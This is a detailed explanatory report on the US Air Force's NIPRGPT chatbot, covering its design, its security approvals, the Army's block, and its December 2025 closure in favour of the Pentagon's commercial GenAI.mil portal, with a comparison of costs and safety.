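# The end of NIPRGPT and the US Air Force's move to commercial generative AI

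## What was NIPRGPT, and was it meant to last?

NIPRGPT was a chatbot that the US Air Force ran for unclassified military work from June 2024. The Air Force shut it down on 31 December 2025 and sent its users to GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models that the Pentagon had launched three weeks earlier for its whole workforce.

The name combines NIPRNet, the military's network for unclassified work, and GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT. Like ChatGPT, the service ran on a large language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes answers to typed requests. As commercial chatbots spread, Air Force leaders wanted to give staff an approved tool to reduce the risk that they would put sensitive material into public ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

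The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed NIPRGPT at its Information Directorate in Rome, New York. In its launch statement, AFRL described it as part of Dark Saber, a software platform and developer community through which airmen and guardians (members of the Space Force, which is also part of the Department of the Air Force) write software for their own services. Collen Roller, the computer scientist who led the project, described his team as "literally three guys" who had built around a dozen web applications (GovCIO Media & Research, *How Federal Agencies Are Building Secure, Mission-Ready GPTs*). They worked closely with Platform One and Cloud One, the department's much larger software and cloud-hosting programs.

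Any uniformed member, civilian employee or contractor with a Common Access Card, the Pentagon's standard identity card, could register. NIPRGPT was free for users and their units. Places were limited at first, and Shaw warned in *NIPRGPT*, a 2024 article from Vandenberg Space Force Base, that readers might be put on a waitlist. Staff of the other services could also log in, although the Army blocked the site from its networks in April 2025.

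### How a request worked

To start a session, users had to prove their identity with the card and accept the government's standard notice that it may monitor, intercept and search anything on the system. They then saw an ordinary chat window, where they could type a question or ask for a draft memo or a piece of code. In the simplest case, the model answered from what it had learned in training.

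That is of limited use to someone whose work depends on a unit's own instructions and plans, which no general model was trained on. The service therefore offered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first looks up passages in chosen documents and the model then answers from them. Users uploaded files to a personal workspace and asked questions about them. In the usual design, software cuts such files into short passages, ranks the passages by how close they are in meaning to the question, and gives the best few to the model along with the question, without changing the model itself. Nordot reported at the launch that the laboratory was not training its models or refining their responses based on what users typed.

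Alexis Bonnell, AFRL's chief information officer, told reporters in July 2024 that most users had gone beyond simple questions and were using RAG to fit NIPRGPT to their own jobs (Military Times, *Air Force's ChatGPT-like AI pilot draws 80K users in initial months*, 2024). Bonnell thought this meant people no longer had to wait for somebody to build them a dashboard or upgrade a major system.

Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, known as hallucinations, and the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) made users responsible for checking the answers they received. The department encrypted each workspace and kept its documents private from colleagues unless the owner shared them, but the monitoring notice covered everything stored on the system.

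### What users could and could not enter

A large share of military paperwork is unclassified but not public. It is called controlled unclassified information (CUI), and rules require staff to protect it. The technical design of NIPRGPT was itself CUI, which is one reason outsiders know so little about how it worked internally.

A system needed two approvals to hold such material. The first was authorization at Impact Level 5 (IL5), the Pentagon's grade for cloud systems that hold its more sensitive unclassified data, including CUI. The second was an Authority to Operate (ATO), a designated official's formal decision that the system's security risks are acceptable and people may use it.

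NIPRGPT gained broader approval over time. An undated early notice on Tradewind AI, a Pentagon website for AI projects and purchasing, limited the prototype to Impact Level 4 and to research, development, experimentation and related support. By July 2025 the Department of the Air Force listed the service at Impact Level 5, one level higher, with an authorization to operate that covered "operational purposes", meaning real work as well as trials.

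The department still kept several kinds of data out:

- classified information of any sort
- technical data under US arms-export rules or other export controls
- records under the Privacy Act, and personally identifiable information generally
- health information that federal law protects

Some of these, such as export-controlled data and privacy records, are common categories of CUI, so the permission was narrower than the IL5 label suggests. A personnel clerk could not paste in a roster with names and birth dates, and an engineer could not upload an export-controlled drawing. The department also warned that harmless items can become sensitive, or even classified, once somebody gathers enough of them in one place.

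### How much of it did the government build?

Whether NIPRGPT was the government's own AI, as its users tended to think, depends on which part of the service is meant. A chatbot service needs a model to write the text, computers to host it, and an application that provides the log-in, chat window and document search. It also needs support, from fixing faults to teaching people how to use it, and, in a military setting, security approval.

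The Air Force used existing models instead of making its own. Officials said at the launch that AFRL had used publicly available ones, according to C4ISRNET's *Air Force, Space Force unveil tool for AI experimentation* (2024), and Nordot described them as open-source models that the laboratory hosted itself. Self-hosting means running a model on machines you control, so requests don't go to the company that trained it. The Air Force never disclosed which models it used. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that they reportedly included customized versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Neither is open-source, so if the report is correct, the service had moved beyond the open-source models it started with.

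Hosting was also a mixture, and computing power was scarce. Amanda Bullock, AFRL's lead for artificial intelligence, said in November 2024 that the computing power "is not there". Neither the laboratory's high-performance computers nor its commercial vendors had the right kind. Bullock partly blamed Congress for not planning for a technology that arrived so fast. The team quickly had to switch to a modular design that could spread the load across different providers, as she explained in DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force's experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*. Google's cloud was probably among them by 2025. That August, the Air Force's innovation arm picked Arize AI, which sells tools for testing and monitoring AI applications, for a contract worth about $1.2 million a year. Intelligence Community News' *Arize AI earns AFWERX direct-to-Phase II SBIR contract* gives the contract's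 subject as "NIPRGPT / GCP AI enhancement", and GCP is the usual abbreviation for Google Cloud Platform.

Accounts differ most about the application. Roller's three-person team wrote the original. In December 2025, a department spokesperson described NIPRGPT as a set of commercial tools that industry had integrated in coordination with AFRL, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. The spokesperson had some reason to stress the commercial side, since the department was about to move everyone to a commercial product. But the description has some support. The Arize contract shows that at least one company worked on the service in 2025. The department also timed the closure to the end of a contract, which would make little sense if government scientists had been running everything alone.

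The government remained responsible for security approval and oversight. An authorizing official was responsible for the ATO, and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network infrastructure, monitored for attacks. AFRL also handled much of the training. *Tailoring Generative AI* (Hawkins, 2025) reported that the laboratory was writing guides with sample prompts for particular jobs. Guides for supervisors, administrative staff and human resources were ready by that spring, and guides for acquisition, legal and public affairs staff were to follow. Hands-on workshops were also in preparation. An editor's note says that NIPRGPT helped create the article.

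The term "government-built" fairly describes how NIPRGPT was assembled and run, but not the models inside it. Controlling the application still had practical value. Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, used NIPRGPT's code to build CENTGPT, a chatbot for its classified networks, GovCIO Media & Research reported. An organization that only buys access to a company's chatbot cannot normally do that.

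### Who used it, and for what

AFRL counted more than 80,000 users in the first three months. By the end, the department counted more than 700,000 across the Pentagon. ExecutiveGov puts the workforce that GenAI.mil serves at three million, so nearly one in four of them had used NIPRGPT. These figures include anyone who had ever used the service, so they don't show how many people used it every week.

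Even so, the number of users surprised Roller's team, which built NIPRGPT. The team had expected users only from within AFRL and had assumed that everyone else would try to get around government systems and use ChatGPT.

In November 2024, Bullock said NIPRGPT was mainly used to summarize documents, draft them, and help write code. Pilots and other staff whose jobs didn't involve programming were asking it for code, just as engineers were. Roller's favorite use was feeding it the team's meetings and getting back a summary of the day.

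Major Caleb Werner of Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, gave a more detailed account in Defense Acquisition magazine (2025). Werner was setting up a new program and had to turn its strategic plan into a long list of tickets in Jira, a planning tool in which each ticket describes one piece of work. Doing this by hand looked overwhelming, so Werner gave the plan to NIPRGPT and asked for the tickets, each with a description, a definition of when the work was done, and criteria for accepting it. Werner then experimented for two weeks, also using the chatbot to write code that automated other chores. Tasks that had taken two or three people a full week now took one person an hour or two, by Werner's estimate, and the plans were clearer.

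According to the same article in Defense Acquisition magazine, code from the chatbot often did not match the format that Jira would import, and Werner had to repair it by hand in WordPad, a basic text editor. Sometimes the repairs used up the time saved. Many colleagues did not know that NIPRGPT existed or how to reach it, and the Air Force network blocked public chatbots, so they had little experience with the technology. This is one enthusiast's report with no controlled measurement, but it shows the kind of work involved, which was repetitive, document-heavy office work with a person checking the result. Werner also valued that the government had developed the tool and held its source code, so it could adapt the tool and install it on secure internal systems.

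### A bridge to commercial tools

AFRL never presented NIPRGPT as a permanent product. The June 2024 launch statement called it an "experimental bridge", and Bonnell explained that staff could practice on something simpler while large commercial tools went through the Pentagon's security checks. In AFCEA's *Air Force Enables 'Responsible' Experimenting With Generative AI*, Chandra Donelson, then the department's acting chief data and AI officer, said the department was not committing to any model, technology or vendor because it was "too early in the process".

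The experiment was also meant to make the department a better customer. By watching how people used a free tool, the department would learn which features they wanted and what those features might be worth. Bonnell told reporters at the launch that once commercial products cleared security, "we are all the more smart when we buy them". In July she spoke of using that evidence in negotiations.

Bullock was blunter at an industry summit in November 2024, saying that AFRL did not expect NIPRGPT to be "the tool that goes forward" and that she hoped commercial tools would "vastly surpass" it. When enthusiastic users asked for better features, or for a NIPRGPT of their own, her team told them they needed a commercial partner's tool or something a small business already sold. Bonnell said at the same event that full deployment was not the goal, according to MeriTalk. The shortage of computing power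 gave the laboratory a practical reason to think this way, because every new user and every larger model added to the load on a system that was already strained.

These statements came more than a year before the closure, so when a spokesperson called NIPRGPT a "pathfinder" in December 2025, it was not an excuse invented to justify shutting it down.

They left the date open, though, and by 2025 the service looked less temporary than it had at the start. It had approval for operational use, training guides for particular jobs, and hundreds of thousands of users. DefenseScoop reported that the department had planned to retire it in 2026. The work the department gave Arize in August 2025 was a 12-month effort that would have run well into 2026.

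## Why did the Air Force close it, and how was the move carried out?

The Air Force had already planned to retire NIPRGPT during 2026, and it brought the date forward once the Pentagon had a department-wide tool. The contract for the service was also about to expire. Officials said the experiment had served its purpose, and none said it had failed.

DefenseScoop, the only outlet to report the earlier plan, did not say who made it, when, or which month of 2026 it was meant for. The plan is consistent with AFRL's statements since 2024 that NIPRGPT was temporary, and with what other parts of the Air Force were doing by mid-2025. That June, an office at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts asked companies for an AI tool that would work inside Microsoft's office software, including Outlook and Teams. The request, Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *AFLCMC/HNI Artificial Intelligence (AI)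 Capabilities* (2025), covered summaries of emails and meetings, drafts based on stored files, and prices for the whole Department of the Air Force. It did not mention NIPRGPT or commit the Air Force to buying anything. But summarizing and drafting were two of NIPRGPT's main uses, so the Air Force was at least exploring commercial alternatives six months before the closure.

### The launch of GenAI.mil

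The White House added pressure with its AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025. The plan said the United States "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" and called on the Pentagon to use AI in everything from combat to back-office work, MeriTalk reported. That summer the Pentagon also announced contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The contracts were for "frontier" AI, the industry's term for the most capable models.

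GenAI.mil opened on 9 December with a single product, Gemini for Government, a version of Google's AI tools for public agencies. The War Department (2025), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, said more companies' models would follow and that the launch carried out the president's July mandate. The new portal's stated features closely resembled NIPRGPT's. Users reached it through the unclassified network with a Common Access Card, it had IL5 approval for CUI, and it offered RAG. It could also use Google Search to answer questions.

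The portal came from a team in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which Under Secretary Emil Michael runs. He wanted to give people the technology and let them learn by using it. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale*, Michael told reporters days before the launch that the Pentagon would start pushing AI tools to its three million users within days or weeks, and compared the change to the arrival of touchscreen phones.

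Many staff first heard of GenAI.mil from a pop-up on their work computers. Some wondered whether it was a cybersecurity test, according to Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*. Posters and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then assured them that it was real. Hegseth expected everyone to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", and wanted them to use AI in their work every day. Gemini was the first of several planned applications, he wrote in the email, which Arroyo (2025) also summarized in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*.

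Neither Lopez nor Arroyo reports that the military services were told to close their own chatbots. DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026) reported that the Army, which was under the same order, kept CamoGPT. So the Air Force could probably choose whether to close NIPRGPT, or at least how quickly.

### The reasons officials gave

The Air Force data and AI office told staff about the closure in a memo that December. The public knows the memo only through DefenseScoop, which obtained a copy and quoted parts of it.

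In those parts, the office gave one reason for the date, saying that NIPRGPT would close on 31 December "upon the conclusion of the current contract". It said users should move to GenAI.mil or another approved system. DefenseScoop's report does not identify the contract, but it was presumably not the Arize one, which was due to run well into 2026. The expiry explains the date better than the decision to close, because the Air Force had meant to keep NIPRGPT going into 2026 and so must have expected to extend the contract or find another way to pay for the service. With GenAI.mil available, it had much less reason to do so.

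A Department of the Air Force spokesperson gave the "pathfinder" explanation, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that NIPRGPT was meant to "rapidly demonstrate the value of generative AI". The spokesperson said that data on how people used it had informed the Pentagon's AI strategy and its view of the risks, and that the lessons had helped to shape requirements, safeguards and governance. This is plausible but hard to check, because the spokesperson did not name any feature or rule of GenAI.mil that came from NIPRGPT.

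Other evidence offers only partial support. Collen Roller, who had led the NIPRGPT project and had since left AFRL, told GovCIO Media & Research that GenAI.mil was "the next step towards an enterprise AI platform", meaning one for the whole organization. In *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation*, Lane describes how the Air Force division that had sent out the June request to industry helped develop and launch the new portal. The article shows that the Air Force contributed people, but it does not mention NIPRGPT, so it does not establish whether the Air Force also contributed what it had learned from its chatbot.

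About a month after the closure, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink gave simplicity as a further reason. He wrote on X in late January 2026 that the Air Force and Space Force had "officially adopted GenAI.mil as our enterprise AI platform", and that they were phasing out "legacy AI systems" and "simplifying our capabilities". The post does not name NIPRGPT, but Perez, reporting for MeriTalk, and Collins (2026), in *Air Force Replaces Legacy AI Tools With GenAI.mil*, both counted it among those systems. On 29 January the office of the department's chief information officer also praised the move to "a single, secure platform".

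When Meink made his announcement, NIPRGPT had already been offline for four weeks, and Hegseth had made GenAI.mil one of the Pentagon's priority AI projects earlier that month, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

Still, the argument from simplicity was consistent with wider policy. Hegseth had ordered the services to prefer commercial technology, and Air Force technology managers were already cutting back on custom work. "Our target is 95 percent out of the box," George Forbes, a digital operations director at Air Force headquarters, said on 12 December in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force IT Leaders Adopt Commercial-First Strategy*. The Department of the Air Force (2026) said in an AI strategy it cleared for publication in April 2026 that it would prioritize proven tools that already served the whole department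 or the whole Pentagon, and would consolidate duplicates. Meink's foreword called for moving from "deliberate experimentation" to use across the organization. NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot that did much the same job as GenAI.mil, was unlikely to survive under such a policy.

Officials did not cite a failure of the tool, a security breach or a cost figure in any of these statements as the reason for closing it. The Army had blocked NIPRGPT in April 2025, but the Air Force did not cite the block, and that July it was still publicly vouching for the service's security. Officials rarely disclose such problems when they end a program, so their silence doesn't rule out a hidden failure. But the closure makes sense without one, because the service was temporary, its contract was ending, and a replacement had just arrived with the defense secretary's backing.

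### Three weeks to move out

Users had little time to switch. NIPRGPT closed 22 days after GenAI.mil launched, and that period included Christmas. DefenseScoop did not give the exact date of the memo, so some people may have had even less warning.

What they stood to lose depended on what they had stored, as the memo's instructions show:

| What a user had in NIPRGPT | What the memo said about it |
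|---|---|
| Chat history | No longer available after the closure |
| Workspaces | No longer available after the closure |
| Uploaded files | No automatic transfer to GenAI.mil |
| Finished official products, such as memos and slides | Should already be in the department's official repositories |
| Critical content that existed only in NIPRGPT | Users should export or rebuild it and store it in an official repository |

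The Air Force did not provide an export tool, DefenseScoop reported, so people had to save their material themselves. Many would have had nothing worth keeping, such as those who had only used the chatbot to tidy up emails. Those who had used RAG to build a workspace around their unit's documents had more to save. Such a workspace is valuable for its selection of documents and for the prompts its owner has worked out by trial and error. Users who still had the original files could upload them to GenAI.mil, but anyone who wanted their old prompts and answers had to copy them from the chat history before the deadline.

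The memo was based on the assumption that finished work was already stored somewhere safe. That was reasonable for signed memos and delivered briefings, but less so for half-finished drafts and working notes, which people often leave in the tool where they wrote them.

NIPRGPT workspaces were private by default, so a unit could not simply collect everything its members had stored. If someone was away over the holidays, colleagues could save only the files that person had already shared. The Air Force did not say how many of the 700,000 people who had used NIPRGPT still had anything stored in it.

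The data and AI office also acknowledged in the memo that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need" and said it was working to identify what was missing. It promised more guidance, "necessary stop-gaps" and long-term solutions for particular missions, but gave no dates for any of these, even though the date for closing NIPRGPT was firm.

Training was behind schedule too. The Pentagon had announced free training for all its staff, and the portal linked to online material. But a little over a week after the launch, sources told DefenseScoop (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*) that they were still waiting for comprehensive guides or formal training.

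The rush looks at least partly avoidable. Several officials told DefenseScoop that they had known for months that GenAI.mil was coming, though they had not expected it to arrive the way it did. The Hanscom team had helped prepare GenAI.mil. Some people in the Department of the Air Force therefore had time to think about NIPRGPT's users, but it is unclear whether the data and AI office did. That office may have expected NIPRGPT to close later in 2026, which would have left months to build an export tool.

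### The data left behind

Days before the closure, the Air Force had not finished deciding what to do with the material left on NIPRGPT's servers, some of which was probably CUI. Its spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department was "finalizing" a disposition and transition plan and would follow its established policies on records, cybersecurity and data governance. In records management, "disposition" is the decision to keep, transfer or destroy old records.

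The spokesperson said the plan would meet two standards. One, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a catalog of security and privacy controls. The other, from the Committee on National Security Systems, explains how to choose among those controls for national security systems. According to the Department of the Air Force, NIPRGPT's ATO had also been based partly on both standards. They cover matters such as protecting stored data and wiping disks securely, but separate records rules determine how long an office must keep a particular chat or file. So users learned from the answer that the Air Force would handle their data securely, but not whether it would keep or delete the data.

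Besides storing files and chats, the system logged and audited every interaction, and the spokesperson had praised the "real-world usage data" that the experiment produced. The Air Force may well have kept some of this data after users lost access, but it has not said so.

No published account has since explained what happened to the data or whether the promised stop-gaps arrived. GenAI.mil added more models, including xAI's Grok and then ChatGPT, which the Pentagon announced on 9 February 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. These models may have filled some of the gaps the memo referred to, but they could not restore users' lost workspaces.

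The Pentagon handled a later closure differently. In June 2026 its Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO (2026), announced that it was moving the search functions of GAMECHANGER, an older tool for finding military policies, into GenAI.mil, so users could expect to find the tool's main function there. This move was also easier, because GAMECHANGER searched a shared library of policy documents, whereas NIPRGPT held individual users' private workspaces.

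## Was the commercial route cheaper or safer?

The public evidence is not enough to show that the commercial route was cheaper or safer. NIPRGPT and GenAI.mil had the same level of security authorization and similar limits on what users could enter. Google's introductory price made GenAI.mil look almost free, but the Air Force never published what NIPRGPT cost.

### Why the Army blocked NIPRGPT

The most serious public challenge to NIPRGPT's security came from the Army, which blocked the chatbot from its networks in April 2025. *Army Blocks Air Force’s AI Program Over Data Security Concerns* (Waterman, 2025) reported that June that the Army had cited cybersecurity and data governance, which covers who may hold information and what they may do with it.

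Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, gave fuller reasons in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI*. He called early government chatbots such as NIPRGPT "great for training" but said "the security posture wasn't where we felt comfortable". He was especially worried about personal information and, in a couple of cases, sensitive contract data. The Army blocked other systems as well as NIPRGPT, and Garciga said he did not mean the decision as a criticism of the people who had built them.

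Garciga was also concerned about records. He had just signed an Army policy that applied record-keeping and freedom-of-information rules to AI. Using an AI tool, he said, "doesn't absolve you from meeting those requirements". If an Army contracting officer drafted the case for a purchase in a private NIPRGPT workspace and a journalist later requested the Army's records on it, the Army would have to find and release them, but the drafts would be on a system that the Air Force controlled.

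Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer of the Army's cloud agency, described the block as part of a move from experiments to real work. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the aim was "a governance framework for AI used in a production state".

The Army was also about to offer its own chatbot service, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which was supplied by the company Ask Sage and launched in May 2025. Breaking Defense placed the block after that launch, but Garciga dated the decision to April, so the Army may have cut off NIPRGPT before its replacement was open. Having its own service gave the Army another reason to steer its staff away from a free rival, though that does not make its security concerns insincere.

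### The Air Force's answer

On 8 July, two weeks after Waterman's report, the Air Force cleared its NIPRGPT security FAQ for release. The document addresses several of the same worries, though it does not mention the Army. The Department of the Air Force cited the ATO, the IL5 authorization, the outside monitoring and the ban on personal information. It also said that independent assessors had checked the security controls, and that a certified Pentagon red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, had extensively tested the infrastructure and the models.

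These are an operator's claims about its own system. The Air Force did not publish the red team's findings, and Garciga did not describe a breach or a specific technical flaw, so outsiders cannot tell whether NIPRGPT had a serious weakness.

The two services may have disagreed less than it seemed. The Air Force's ban on personal information was an instruction to users, repeated in the terms of use. The FAQ does not describe any software that would stop someone from pasting in a roster. An official who expected people to break the rule could reasonably want more protection. The FAQ also does not discuss freedom-of-information requests or how long the Air Force would keep records, which were a large part of Garciga's case.

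The Army could refuse a system that the Air Force had approved, because an ATO is one official's judgment about risk and does not bind other organizations. Pentagon policy encourages the services to reuse each other's security evidence, but each service decides what its own networks may connect to. Officials can reach different decisions from the same test results because they are responsible for different data and have different alternatives.

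### Was GenAI.mil any safer?

The Department of War launched GenAI.mil at IL5, the same authorization level as NIPRGPT. Jamison (2026) reports in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* that ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, the portal's versions of those chatbots, have the same accreditation. The Army's Workspace also ran on an IL5 service, so a difference in authorization level cannot explain why the Army preferred it to NIPRGPT.

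Early rules for users were also similar. MeriTalk reported that when the Marine Corps adopted GenAI.mil, it barred staff from entering personally identifiable information, protected health information or classified material.

A large vendor can still offer things that a small laboratory team finds hard to provide. Google Cloud (2025) promised regular upgrades to new models and the capacity to serve three million people, while AFRL had struggled to find enough computing power. Garciga argued that companies had already put a lot of work into security and record-keeping because banks, health care providers and drug manufacturers face similar legal duties. That is plausible, but he also described how much work remained for the customer. The Army was still renegotiating service agreements with its software suppliers and checking that they had turned on the right safeguards, and he said, "I'm sure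 we're going to miss some things."

Google said it would never use the Pentagon's data to train its "public models". That addresses the best-known fear about commercial chatbots, although AFRL had said at NIPRGPT's launch that it was not training on users' requests either. Google's announcement does not cover how long the company keeps prompts and files, what it logs, or which employees can see the logs. The service must keep some material, since the Marine Corps listed persistent chat histories among its features.

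GenAI.mil could also use Google Search to check its answers, while the Air Force said NIPRGPT had no access to systems beyond its authorized boundaries. Search can make answers more current and accurate, but Google did not say in its announcement how much of a user's request reaches the search engine.

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the AI industry. After the Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies in mid-2025, she argued that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had allowed, and that commercial models pose a greater security threat than models built for military use. She also warned that a company can change how its model behaves at any time, citing Grok, which praised Adolf Hitler after its maker, xAI, changed the model's standing instructions.

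Khlaaf was mainly concerned with critical military work, where errors can do much more harm than in a draft memo. Her comparison with purpose-built military models does not favor NIPRGPT either, because AFRL used general-purpose models made by others. Her point about control is more relevant, because AFRL could decide when to replace the open-source models it hosted and could test new ones first. A customer of a commercial service gets improvements sooner but has less say over unwanted changes.

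Neither kind of service can do much about careless users. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force brigadier general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, warned about people entering information into a system not designed for it. "Once it's in, it's part of the system," he told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### Was the government paying for something it could buy?

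Some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting time and money on its own system when it could use existing commercial ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Garciga made a similar argument about the whole military. "Everybody was doing a science project," he said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion*. He thought the government should buy AI for ordinary office work instead of trying to copy it, but he considered military tasks such as targeting and battle planning separate.

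Nicolas Chaillan argued most forcefully for buying commercial tools in *AI.gov*, a June 2025 commentary in Nextgov/FCW. He had been the first chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force, and later founded the company Ask Sage. The commentary criticized a chatbot project at the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, but its argument applies equally to NIPRGPT. Chaillan wrote that in-house tools often cost more than commercial licenses, have fewer features and improve more slowly, and that they discourage companies from paying for the security approvals that government customers require. He gave no cost figures, and his company stood to gain if agencies took his advice.

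Chaillan later attacked GenAI.mil too, even though it offered commercial models. In February 2026 he called the launch "beyond stupid, wasteful and moronic", according to Koppelman and Spendley's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*. By then he had a further interest, because BigBear.ai, a defense contractor, had agreed in November 2025 to buy Ask Sage for $250 million and had named him its chief technology officer. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which was free to users and did much the same job as Ask Sage, 29 days after BigBear announced the deal. Koppelman and Spendley's publisher, Hunterbrook, also had money at stake, because its investment arm was betting that BigBear's shares would fall.

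These interests are a reason to check Chaillan's claims rather than dismiss them. Anyone with access could verify his complaint that GenAI.mil users had to start from scratch each time they switched models. His criticism also shows that GenAI.mil was only partly commercial, since the Pentagon bought the models but ran the portal itself. Ask Sage sells a similar layer on top of other companies' models.

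AFRL could defend itself with the argument it had made at the launch, that a free trial service would make the department a better-informed buyer. A free tool also lets people try ideas that may come to nothing without having to justify the expense, although someone still had to pay for the computers and staff.

The argument that NIPRGPT duplicated commercial tools grew stronger over time. In June 2024 it was at least partly a stopgap while larger commercial tools awaited security approval. By December 2025 one of those tools was available to the whole Pentagon, so there was much less reason to pay for NIPRGPT as well.

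### What the contract figures cover

Several large sums appear in coverage of military chatbots, but they are for different things.

The Army gave Ask Sage a contract for the Workspace with a ceiling of $49 million and a five-year ordering period, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025). The ceiling is the most the Army can order, so actual spending may be far lower. Staff could use the Workspace free for 30 days. After that, they needed tokens, the small chunks of text by which AI companies usually measure and charge for use. The Army's central technology office had bought a limited supply, and units could buy more. A unit that uses the chatbot heavily pays more, so managers have a reason to ask whether the work is worth the money, but they may also discourage people from experimenting.

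In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office added a one-year, $10 million contract with Ask Sage that extended the Workspace to the Joint Staff, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the 11 combatant commands, which direct US forces around the world. Breaking Defense reported that the Workspace had gained about 19,000 users in less than 45 days, and said the free trial may have helped.

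The Pentagon's four frontier AI contracts also had ceilings, of up to $200 million each. OpenAI's came first, and Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that its full value was only 2 percent of the company's claimed annual revenue. The contracts were meant to apply advanced AI to national security problems, a much wider purpose than running an office chatbot. eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google's Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* described GenAI.mil as the result of Google's contract, but the contract's ceiling does not show what the portal cost. The four ceilings total $800 million, which is a limit on spending across all the contracts, not the price of GenAI.mil or an amount the Pentagon has spent.

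The main public cost figure for NIPRGPT is the Arize AI contract, at about $1.2 million a year. Arize AI's *Arize’s AI and agent engineering tools will be adapted* describes research into tools that would improve prompts automatically and measure the quality of answers. The contract did not pay for running the chatbot. The Air Force has not published the value of the contract whose expiry set the closing date.

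AFRL has also been secretive about related spending. 404 Media found that the laboratory paid more than $100,000 to a company that provides generative AI to other parts of the Pentagon. When the outlet requested the records, AFRL sent many completely redacted pages.

### The 47-cent price

The best-documented price is for Gemini for Government, the first product on GenAI.mil. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that federal agencies could buy it for $0.47 per agency, and FedScoop reported that the price covered one year.

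This was a promotion. Carahsoft, which resells Google's products, says in its guide *Gemini for Government via GSA OneGov* that an agency got a standard setup for 1,000 users and could add more at no charge, but would have to renew at a price per user once the promotion ended. The deal also included setting up the cloud system and training staff, according to Carahsoft's *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*.

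Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of GenAI.mil, linked this price to the portal in an interview on launch day. According to TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, *Under Secretary Emil Michael* (2025), he expected the Pentagon to pay market rates eventually. In the meantime, Google would gain customers and staff could use the service without worrying about a token budget. The summary gives the price as 47 cents per user, or about $1.4 million for three million people. GSA's "per agency" is more reliable, since GSA negotiated the deal and the summary also wrongly places the service on classified networks. Either price is tiny for a service of this size.

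Google has kept extending the offer, most recently when a term expired in mid-November 2026 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Other companies have moved toward charging by usage. In September, OpenAI replaced its flat fee for federal agencies with discounted token-based prices (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*), in a deal that runs through 2028 (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). In October, Anthropic offered agencies 40 percent off token-based use of its Claude models, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

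These are government-wide offers, and the Pentagon may have separate terms for GenAI.mil. But if it also ends up paying by the token, its bill will rise as staff use the portal more, as Hegseth has told them to do.

### What a fair comparison would need

A proper comparison would cover the same period and a similar amount of use, and would include every major cost. Most of the figures are missing:

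| Cost | NIPRGPT | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Not disclosed | At least partly included in Google's introductory price |
| Model licenses or tokens | Not disclosed | $0.47 per agency for Gemini under the promotion; long-term cost unknown |
| Staff and contractors | Three developers at first; later total not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Security approval and monitoring | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
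| Migration | Not applicable | Staff time spent moving files and rebuilding workspaces; not measured |

GovCIO Media reported that the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes continued support for GenAI.mil, so the portal still costs money beyond whatever Google charges for Gemini.

The comparison should also include the value of the work, which is hard to measure. The Army said its Workspace had updated 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week, which would have taken people 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. But the Army did not say how long staff spent checking the results, or how many were wrong. Without that information, a cheap chatbot could appear to save money even if its users spend a lot of time correcting its work.

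The Air Force's choice in December 2025 was narrower, because the Pentagon was going to pay for GenAI.mil whether or not airmen used it. Any money spent on keeping NIPRGPT open would have been an extra cost. Closing it probably saved the Air Force money in the short term, even counting the hours users spent moving their work. That does not show that commercial AI will be cheaper over several years. If NIPRGPT did use Gemini and Claude by the end, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, rising token prices may have affected it too.

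## What did users gain and lose, and how did the replacement fare?

GenAI.mil reached more than twice as many people in less than ten months as NIPRGPT had in eighteen. At least one senior user thought its first model, Google's Gemini, was among the best the military had supplied. People who knew the older tools well complained of missing features and less control over sources. Two of the other models the Pentagon had promised arrived only at the end of August 2026, and a dispute over permitted uses kept a third, Anthropic's Claude, off the portal.

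### First reactions

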